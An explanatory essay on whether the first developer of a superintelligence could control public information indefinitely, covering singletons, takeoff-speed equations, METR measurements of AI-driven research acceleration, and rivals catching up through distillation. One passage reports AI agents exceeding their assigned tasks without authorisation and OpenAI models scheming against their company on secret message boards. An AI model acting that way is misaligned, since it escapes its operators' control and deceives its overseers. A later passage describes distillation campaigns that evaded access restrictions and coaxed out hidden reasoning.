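# Can the first developer of a superintelligent AI keep control of public information indefinitely?

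## What the question asks and what it assumes

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. None exists yet, though several companies say they aim to build one. The first developer, meaning the company or state that builds one before anyone else, would have the most powerful tools in the world for affecting events. If people also relied on its AI to tell them what was happening, it would greatly influence how they understood those events. The question is whether such a developer could permanently determine what everyone else can find out and believe. Public information here means the facts, records and arguments that people outside the developer can find, check and discuss.

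*Extreme power concentration*, an essay from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, imagines one company holding both positions. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds an AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists can. Competitors are only months behind. The US government, worried about China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another company, Paradox, the council's forecasts predict economic collapse and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers, mostly weaker Apex or Paradox models, get a persuasive case for the merger. By 2035 the two companies' executives control the systems behind all the major information channels, from news analysis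 to government briefings. They could seize the council outright, but they see no need to.

No real company is in that position. As an example of the scale of question answering, ChatGPT has 1.2 billion active users and handles about one search-like query for every five of Google's, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). The ratio comes from OpenAI, which counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web. Other traffic data give a different picture, according to Southern's *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (2026).

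### Influence, dominance and monopoly

Control over information comes in degrees, and evidence for a weak degree says little about a strong one.

Influence means changing what people believe while they can still get information elsewhere. ChatGPT has this influence now. 80,000 Hours worries about AI advisers whose answers slightly favour the company that built them, either because the company wanted that or because nobody considered how training would bias them. Even a slight bias reaches many people when a chatbot has a billion users. But those users can ask a competitor, and they increasingly do. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% about a year later, while Google Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026).

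Dominance means being most people's main source. Google is dominant in web search. Graphite's *Five Percent*, an industry study, puts all other search engines combined at 10% of use worldwide and 13% in the United States. People still have alternatives to a dominant source. Someone who distrusts Google's results can use another engine, and the results mostly lead to pages that other people wrote.

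Monopoly means that no independent source is left. A developer that goes from 90% of the market to 99% becomes more dominant but still has no monopoly. Even Apex only comes close, because other countries still exist in the story. A monopoly would have to extend to foreign newspapers, paper archives, private letters, and every copy of an open-weight model (an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) on home computers. One surviving source can expose a lie if people can reach it and are willing to believe it, so a developer might also try to influence what people believe without suppressing the source.

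### Where the ideas come from

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any accelerating progress that results from AI doing the research that improves AI. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. People often leave out this condition when they quote the line.

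The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the question of who would hold power afterwards. In a mailing-list message, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) used the word "singleton" but admitted that he was still looking for a good definition. His short paper *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), published in a journal in 2006, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The name comes from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member.

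The term "singleton" covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise stays out of sight. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that some singleton would eventually form, but that estimate includes the benign versions. A singleton doesn't have to control what people read and could leave the press entirely free. But a developer that wants a lasting monopoly on information needs something close to a singleton, because any power outside its reach can keep its own records and publish them.

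The second term, decisive strategic advantage, has its own chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, even if they combine. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) chapter summary for a reading group, separates the question of whether any project gets such an advantage from the question of whether it then uses it to form a singleton. Bostrom's chapter gives reasons to think that a superintelligence acting for itself would be more likely to form a singleton than a human group would. The first developer is a human group, so it might gain the advantage and then hesitate, or disagree about how to use it.

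*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses "strategic monopoly" for much the same position when it is held by one state, and compares a nation that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent actors hold AI of comparable power. Grace points out that copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different parties across society control the copies. In a guest contribution to the same summary, the researcher Paul Christiano argues that technology normally spreads this way, because inventors usually gain more by selling an invention than by keeping it to themselves, and a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than everybody else combined. On this view, anyone who thinks AI is an exception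 has to show why. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

### Why "indefinitely" is so much to ask

Governments commonly control information for some years, but indefinite control would be a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that is very unlikely to be reversed for a very long time.

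Keeping control indefinitely is much harder than keeping it for a long time. Suppose that each year carries a 1% chance that something, perhaps a leak, a defection or a new rival, ends the developer's control. The developer then has a 90% chance of keeping control for ten years, a 37% chance for a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance for a thousand years. Any fixed yearly risk, however small, eventually brings the chance close to zero. Control has a real chance of lasting indefinitely only if the yearly risk keeps shrinking, fast enough that all the future risks add up to a finite sum.

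Advancing technology makes it harder to keep control indefinitely, since a lead that is enough today may not be enough later. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones.

Bostrom, on the other hand, gives a reason for thinking that a singleton is a special case. When a single state stagnates or turns bad, other states may overtake or invade it, and some of its people may emigrate. Foreign ideas seep in, and reformers can point to better-run societies. A bad singleton faces none of these pressures because there are no other societies outside it. He wrote that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress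 internal challenges, but he does not try to show in the paper that such technologies would work.

### Supposing that alignment is solved

None of this gets going unless the developer can steer what it has built. Solved alignment means here that the AI reliably does what those who control it intend, whether or not that is good for others. (Some researchers reserve the word "aligned" for AI that is good for humanity in general, which is a stricter standard and would change the question.)

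The answer depends on whether the first developer can control its superintelligent AI and whether that AI would give it overwhelming power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes three views on this. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else, and they assume its operators will keep the system under control. Adherents of the extinction doctrine mostly agree about how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they expect humans to lose control of it. If they are right, the first developer could not control public information indefinitely, because it would lose control of the AI itself. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to automate a great deal of work without giving any one actor the means to prevail over the rest.

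If the AI does what its controllers want, the remaining concern is their intentions. Solving alignment would also remove one of the reasons 80,000 Hours gives for why power might stay spread out, which is that people who want to seize power will be less willing to use an AI that could turn on them. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a personal essay on an OpenAI blog, argues that power has always depended on many people who could refuse to cooperate, including soldiers and police who apply force, officials who run things, and workers who pay taxes. Obedient machines that fight, administer and earn revenue would make their consent unnecessary. Control of information has also depended on cooperation, from censors, editors and engineers who could resign or talk to a journalist.

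Alignment is not solved today. In August 2026 Ball cited an incident, named after the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not authorised. The same month, the technology newsletter Platformer wrote that OpenAI models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards.

People who accept all this still disagree about which danger to prioritise. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks the main danger is that somebody will monopolise superintelligence, and he wants to deliver it to everyone. Platformer replied that concentrated power is frightening but that loss of control is no longer theoretical. An opinion article in Asia Times argued that the focus on losing control is misplaced and that the concentration of informational power in a few companies and states is the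 more serious risk.

### The chain of conditions

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a review of Bostrom's book, lays out the book's main argument as numbered premises so that a reader can see which one to attack. The same treatment works here. For the first developer to control public information indefinitely, five things have to be true:

1. One developer gets ahead of all the others.
2. Its lead grows into a large gap in ability before the others catch up.
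3. Neither its rivals nor any government, including its own, manages to check it.
4. It gains a hold on what people can find out and believe, strong enough to leave no independent source that matters.
5. That hold persists against everything that has ended such control in the past.

All five conditions are necessary, so showing that any one of them fails is enough to answer "no". Each condition can also be likely even though all five together are unlikely. If each has a four-in-five chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about one in three. If each has an even chance, the figure drops to about 3%. These numbers only illustrate the logic.

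The conditions are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were would make the outcome look too improbable. An AI capable enough to produce an enormous gap in the second step would also be very good at the legal work, hacking and propaganda that matter in the third and fourth. The steps could also happen in a different order. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage through propaganda and persuasion, without an attack or economic dominance. In that case, control over belief would come first and lead to the defeat of rivals. There may also be no obvious moment when anyone could see a condition being met or failing. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research group Forethought whom Qureshi interviewed, expects that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup, while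 elections still take place but no longer matter much.

A "no" can also offer little reassurance, depending on which condition fails. If the first or second fails, the world stays multipolar and the developer never gets near control. But if only the fifth fails, people may live under an information monopoly for decades before it ends.

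## How a lead of months can become a large gap in ability

At today's pace of AI progress, a lead of a few months doesn't let any company dominate the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?*, and users can switch between ChatGPT and Claude without losing much. The first developer can leave its rivals behind only if a lead of a few months comes to mean a much larger gap in ability than it does now. That depends mainly on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

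### How AI speeds up AI research

Good's intelligence explosion needs a feedback loop in which each AI helps to build a better one. Parts of that loop already exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists AI systems that have found better training algorithms, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. AI could also design better chips, or improve the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools.

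Such a loop can exist without speeding up progress much. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits it into stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour. More labour raises the total research effort, but researchers also need computing power ("compute") to test their ideas, so extra labour may have to wait for it. More effort then makes the next AI more capable, by an amount that depends on how hard the remaining improvements are to find. With a fixed amount of compute, progress accelerates only if enough of the initial gain in capability carries through all the stages.

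### The growth equation

Many recent models put the whole loop into one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI's ability, t is time, and dA/dt is the rate at which ability grows. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how strongly the growth rate depends on current ability. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

- If r is below 1, doublings get slower. At r = ½, each takes 41% longer than the last, and ability grows with the square of time. At r = 0, ability grows in a straight line, because a better AI improves no faster than a worse one.
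- If r equals 1, every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth.
- If r is above 1, doublings get faster. At r = 2, each takes half as long as the last. If the first takes four months, the next takes two and the one after that takes one, so infinitely many fit into eight months. The curve has a vertical asymptote, a date before which ability passes every finite level.

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation will stop matching reality before the asymptote, though it might fit well over a very large range of ability until then.

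To find out what r depends on, Ord starts from a model of how researchers produce ideas, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is ½, twice as many researchers produce only 41% more. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of researchers, technology in this model grows more slowly than an exponential. Jones attributed the exponential growth we see in reality to a growing population.

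Now suppose that AI does the research. Ord follows a 2026 working paper by Davidson and colleagues in letting A stand for the AI's computational efficiency, roughly how much research work it does per unit of compute. If C is the compute available for research, the amount of AI labour is L = CA. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, so does δC^λ, which takes the place of k. The equation then has the same form as the first one, with r = 1 + λ − β.

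So r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, but it also makes further improvements 2^β times harder to find. Nobody can measure λ or β precisely, and a fairly small difference between them can determine whether progress explodes or slows down. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% more time.

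This derivation describes AI labour becoming more plentiful without the AI becoming any smarter. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself smarter.

### Two developers three months apart

Suppose two developers follow the same curve, and the second is always three months behind the first.

With r = ½, the relative gap narrows by itself. The leader is 1.8 times as capable as the follower a year after starting from nothing, but only 1.2 times as capable after three years.

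If r = 1, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's stays constant. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, a leader who is three months ahead stays 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, times as capable as the follower for as long as the growth lasts.

With r = 2, the ratio depends on how close the leader is to the asymptote. If the leader has T months left, the follower has T + 3, and the leader is (T + 3)/T times as capable. A year before the leader reaches the asymptote, the ratio is 1.25. It rises to 2 at three months, 4 at one month and 31 at three days.

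These figures illustrate the shapes of the curves and measure no real system. They also assume a constant lag, which copying would shorten.

If A means efficiency, as in Ord's derivation, a follower 1.8 times behind could get the same amount of AI labour by using 1.8 times as many chips, which a rich rival might manage, but a follower 31 times behind would need 31 times as many. There may also be little warning. With r = 2, the gap is smaller than it would be under plain exponential growth until about four months before the asymptote, so the race would look close for most of its duration.

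The follower still reaches every level three months after the leader does. If ability eventually levels off, the follower reaches the same plateau three months late and the gap disappears. A fast takeoff therefore gives the leader a period in which it is far ahead. It would have to use that period to stop its rivals, or at least slow them down.

### Fast growth without an asymptote

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any r above 1, even 1.001, produces an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a side effect of the choice of formula. If ability instead follows dA/dt = A log A, it grows as an exponential of an exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but has no asymptote. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit a little from each other's work.

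This would matter little by itself, because only a narrow range of formulas behaves this way. But AI improves in steps. A company trains a model, uses it to help develop the next one, and has to wait for that one to finish training. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount of ability, so there can be no asymptote, however large the improvements are.

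An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings would be complete within four years. If the generations instead took 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, they would also shrink towards zero, but their total length would be infinite, so there would be no asymptote. The size of each improvement matters surprisingly little, because adding the same fixed amount of ability each time is enough if the generations shrink fast enough.

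Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades to design, and a better method for the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but those gains would soon run out if the model inside stayed the same. Ord finds it plausible that growth starts out exponential at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI takes over the work, settles into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally levels off. Limits in the chips, the algorithms or the available training data could make it level off well below the highest possible intelligence.

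This makes a true asymptote less likely, but it doesn't help the follower much, because faster exponential growth is enough to create a huge gap. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. If both developers sped up this much, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 11 days. Once both were growing at the new pace, a three-month lag would mean a more than 300-fold difference in ability.

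### The case against a fast takeoff

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts the growth assumptions behind this argument. An intelligence explosion needs sustained rapid growth, which Thorstad considers an extraordinary claim without matching evidence. Good ideas get harder to find, one bottleneck can hold up an entire process, and exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

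The growth equation already includes the first point, that ideas get harder to find, as β. This prevents acceleration only if it outweighs the growth in AI labour. The chess example depends on the choice of scale. Ord notes that the Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of a player's strength, which tracks the odds of winning. Progress that looks linear in Elo is exponential in those odds, and it isn't clear which is the right measure of ability. For the same reason, people who believe in an explosion can't treat an exponential curve on one scale as proof that ability itself is growing exponentially.

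A shortage of compute could stop a small lead from growing into a large one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can substitute for compute. If it substitutes well, millions of AI researchers could keep speeding up progress using only the chips a company already has. If the two are complements, meaning that extra labour is of little use without extra compute, most of the new researchers would be waiting to run their experiments. Labour and compute were substitutes in the study's baseline model, but complements in a second model that allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier.

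Davidson cites newer evidence from METR's study of Anthropic (discussed below) to argue that AI labour has already roughly doubled the company's speed of progress without any matching acceleration in compute. On a strong bottleneck view, the extra labour should have made little difference, so Davidson considers that view refuted. A bottleneck could still appear somewhat later, which Davidson has always found the most plausible version. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case progress would slow down if a company couldn't keep adding compute.

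Another objection is that physical experiments slow discovery, even for a very intelligent agent. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulates agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses one after another. A more intelligent agent is better at choosing which hypothesis to test, but each test takes the same time for everyone. If one agent deliberately picks a productive hypothesis 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time, with both otherwise guessing at random, the first can be at most nine times as fast. In the simulations, it was between 1.8 times as fast, when there were few bad hypotheses to avoid, and 8.9 times as fast. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a laboratory, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 for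 digital tests.

The ceiling follows from Luuk's assumptions. The model leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence might invent quicker tests, get more information out of each one, or run thousands at once. Luuk also accepts that purely digital work has much weaker bottlenecks, and most AI research is digital. So the argument applies less to the growth of ability than to the later work of turning a software advantage into weapons or factories. If those take years to develop, a rival three months behind has time to catch up.

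### How fast AI is improving now

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, double about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

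The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long humans take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

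It is harder to say what a doubling means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A time horizon therefore can't simply stand in for A in the growth equation. Ord adds that a time horizon could become infinite without superintelligence, because an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested.

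Those tasks also favour what AI does best. Companies can train models intensively on programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up mainly in those two fields, and warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update included some tasks that need judgement. When models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for the feedback loop because an AI that can't tell which research is worth doing still needs people to direct it.

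Real research work shows a similar gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about the tasks AI completes inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

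A more direct approach is to ask whether AI companies are making progress faster than before. Staff from METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main benchmark estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

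The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz also observes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released, so a leader could pull away for some time before anyone outside noticed.

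In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, Google reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview published in late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

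The two companies measure progress differently, so their results may not conflict. But if AI does help one of them much more than the other, the lag between them would grow instead of staying at three months, and the faster company could build a large lead even if r is 1 or less.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates that METR's study implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and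 mid-2028 for the AI that can replace researchers, and a model that includes the effect of further automation gives February 2027. These methods are not fully independent, because METR's study was the biggest single influence on the forecasts and several of the methods rely on the same recent trend.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson is less sure that it will. The new evidence convinced Davidson that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but made Davidson only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating, which "could go either way". Even if it doesn't, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. Starting from a 3.6-month doubling time, that speedup would increase the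 disadvantage of a developer three months behind from 1.8-fold to between 3- and 6-fold.

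## How fast rivals catch up through copying, theft and competition

A three-month lead could come to mean a huge gap in ability, but rivals can shorten the lead by copying the leader's models, hiring its staff or outspending it, and so far they have. In September 2023, OpenAI had most of the market and its GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. Just over a year later, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, as Korinek and Vipra report in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), an economic study of the market for large AI models.

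The leaderboard ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. In November 2024 its formula gave OpenAI's top model about a 55% chance of beating Google's best. This kind of test makes gaps look small, since the same model had only about a 71% chance against the original GPT-4, which was a year and a half older. But customers choose between products in much the same way, and they had several good ones to choose from.

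### Is AI a winner-take-all market?

In a winner-take-all market, a product that is slightly better or earlier ends up with nearly all the customers, as nearly happened in web search. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, many of which lost money for years in fierce competition until only one or a few survived and began to earn monopoly profits. They find some of the same forces in AI.

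The clearest reason the market might support only a few developers is the cost of training. A developer pays to train a model once and can then answer each extra question cheaply, so a company with more customers spreads the training cost over more of them. As a made-up example, suppose all the developers together earn $30 billion a year after running costs, and each must spend $10 billion a year on training to stay competitive. The market can then support three developers. If training costs triple and earnings don't grow, it can support only one. Spending on compute for frontier models did roughly triple every year for about 15 years, and the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. Earnings are growing too, and Korinek and Vipra don't know whether they will grow faster than training costs.

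The richest developers also get the most chips. One estimate from early 2024 put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98%, but Nvidia sells to all the leading developers, so none of them controls the supply. Among countries, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

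They also report that new computing capacity doubles every nine months. At that rate, chips from the past year make up about 60% of all the capacity ever added, so a leader that stopped buying would lose its advantage in chips within a year or two.

Revenue can pay for those purchases, since a better model attracts customers whose money funds the next one. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, treats the long-run gap between open and closed models as a question of economics more than of ability. But the cycle works poorly when products are close substitutes, because developers then cut prices until they barely cover running costs. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was near that point in 2024. Investors can also fund a newcomer that has no customers yet. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding.

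A popular product also gives its developer records of what people ask and which answers satisfy them. Korinek and Vipra say these data improve models but are not the main source of progress. If each extra record improves the model less than the one before, a smaller company can gain almost as much from far fewer users. Interconnects suggests this could change if closed developers start training their models directly on users' feedback while people are using them.

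Other forces that helped the platforms are weaker for AI. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up. Habit keeps people with a product they know, but a programmer can switch models in a minute. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the developer Willison (2026) tried a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot using a tool that works with any service compatible with OpenAI's interface. He had to supply little more than a new address, a key and the model's name. The model cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on an independent index, against 58 for Opus.

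On this evidence, AI is not a winner-take-all market today. Korinek and Vipra's main reason to expect that it might become one is a feedback loop that the platforms never had, in which each AI helps to build a better one. A leader can benefit from this loop without having any customers or releasing its best model.

### How rivals copy a leader

Many of the methods behind today's models are public. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design today's language models rely on, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, which made such models famous, and Google had to catch up. Most AI companies shared their findings on model design fairly freely until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They have since become more secretive, which Korinek and Vipra say has made it harder for newcomers to catch up.

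A rival can learn a lot from a model even if its developer publishes nothing about it. In distillation, a company sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful because the company's model can learn the intermediate steps too. The company still needs a decent model to start from and the chips to train it, but it can skip much of the costly trial and error.

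Distillation seems to happen on a large scale. In a joint advisory, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies used resellers and proxies to get around geographic restrictions, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes automatically when blocked. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it made their progress much faster and cheaper.

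Moonshot, one of the six, disputes the importance of copying. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, by the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), reports that Moonshot credits the jump in performance of its earlier model, Kimi K3, to original work on the architecture. 佘 adds that Moonshot released a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after American companies had strengthened their defences. That is some evidence that Moonshot can do without copying, but it doesn't settle how much copying helped, because a company can keep using outputs it collected earlier. Both sides also have an interest in having their version believed.

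A leader can make distillation harder without shutting its product down. For example, OpenAI hides its models' internal reasoning from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from early July 2026, manipulated conversations to get at this reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI says it disrupted the campaign and is strengthening its defences.

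Many in the debate assume that distillation helps a company follow a rival but not overtake it. A model trained only to imitate another has nothing to learn from in areas where the original fails, so the copying company has to add its own research to get ahead.

Stealing a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine what it can do, would close the gap faster than distillation, because the thief would get the model itself rather than an approximation of the abilities it has shown. A trillion parameters, stored at one or two bytes each, would fit on a portable hard drive. The thief would need enough chips to run the model, and wouldn't automatically get the code, data and know-how needed to train its successor. But if the stolen model could do AI research, the thief could immediately start using it to develop that successor.

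Staff take know-how with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk had co-founded OpenAI before starting xAI. Newcomers often have to hire from the market leaders and pay extra to do so. But researchers also want to work where the chips are, so hiring can strengthen a leader too. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. If AI takes over most of the research, job changes will matter less to rivals catching up, because fewer people will understand the latest model well enough to reproduce it elsewhere.

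Followers also benefit from falling costs. Korinek and Vipra put annual growth at 4.1 times for the compute in frontier models and 3.09 times for spending on it. These rates imply that a given amount of compute got about 25% cheaper each year, before counting any improvement in algorithms. Matching last year's best model therefore keeps getting cheaper, even as building this year's best gets more expensive. Interconnects describes the result as "perpetual catch-up", in which open models become good enough for a task, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable.

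### Advantages and handicaps of being first

Older industries offer examples of both. Procter & Gamble sold the first mass-market disposable nappies. It kept what it learned about making them to itself and took over the shelf space in shops before competitors arrived. It was also lucky, because births rose sharply in the years after the launch.

An early lead can also slow later progress. In 1937 the Dutch historian Jan Romein wrote that he had visited London and wondered why gas still lit its streets when Amsterdam and other capitals had changed to electric light. He concluded that London had put up street lamps before most other cities, so its streets were already lit and replacing the lamps did not seem urgent. Romein called this the handicap of a head start. Later arrivals can also study the pioneer's mistakes and copy what works, which usually costs less than inventing it.

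An AI developer can keep its production methods secret, like Procter & Gamble, but like London it may have spent heavily on equipment for an older technology, in its case data centres built around today's chips and training methods. Superintelligence would probably reduce that handicap. Established companies often fall behind because managers protect existing products or are slow to notice a change. An AI that reliably does what its controllers want could spot these problems and plan how to fix them, though the developer would still have to replace the hardware.

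### The measured gaps

Outsiders can most easily measure how fast followers catch up by looking at open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that the best of them were about three months behind the best public closed models. For each open model, Raschka measured the time from the first day a public closed model had an equal or higher score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed for comparing models over time, to the day the open model's weights became public.

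By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026, counting from the day Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and then it suddenly shrinks. Several earlier flagship releases were between two and six months behind at launch. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3.

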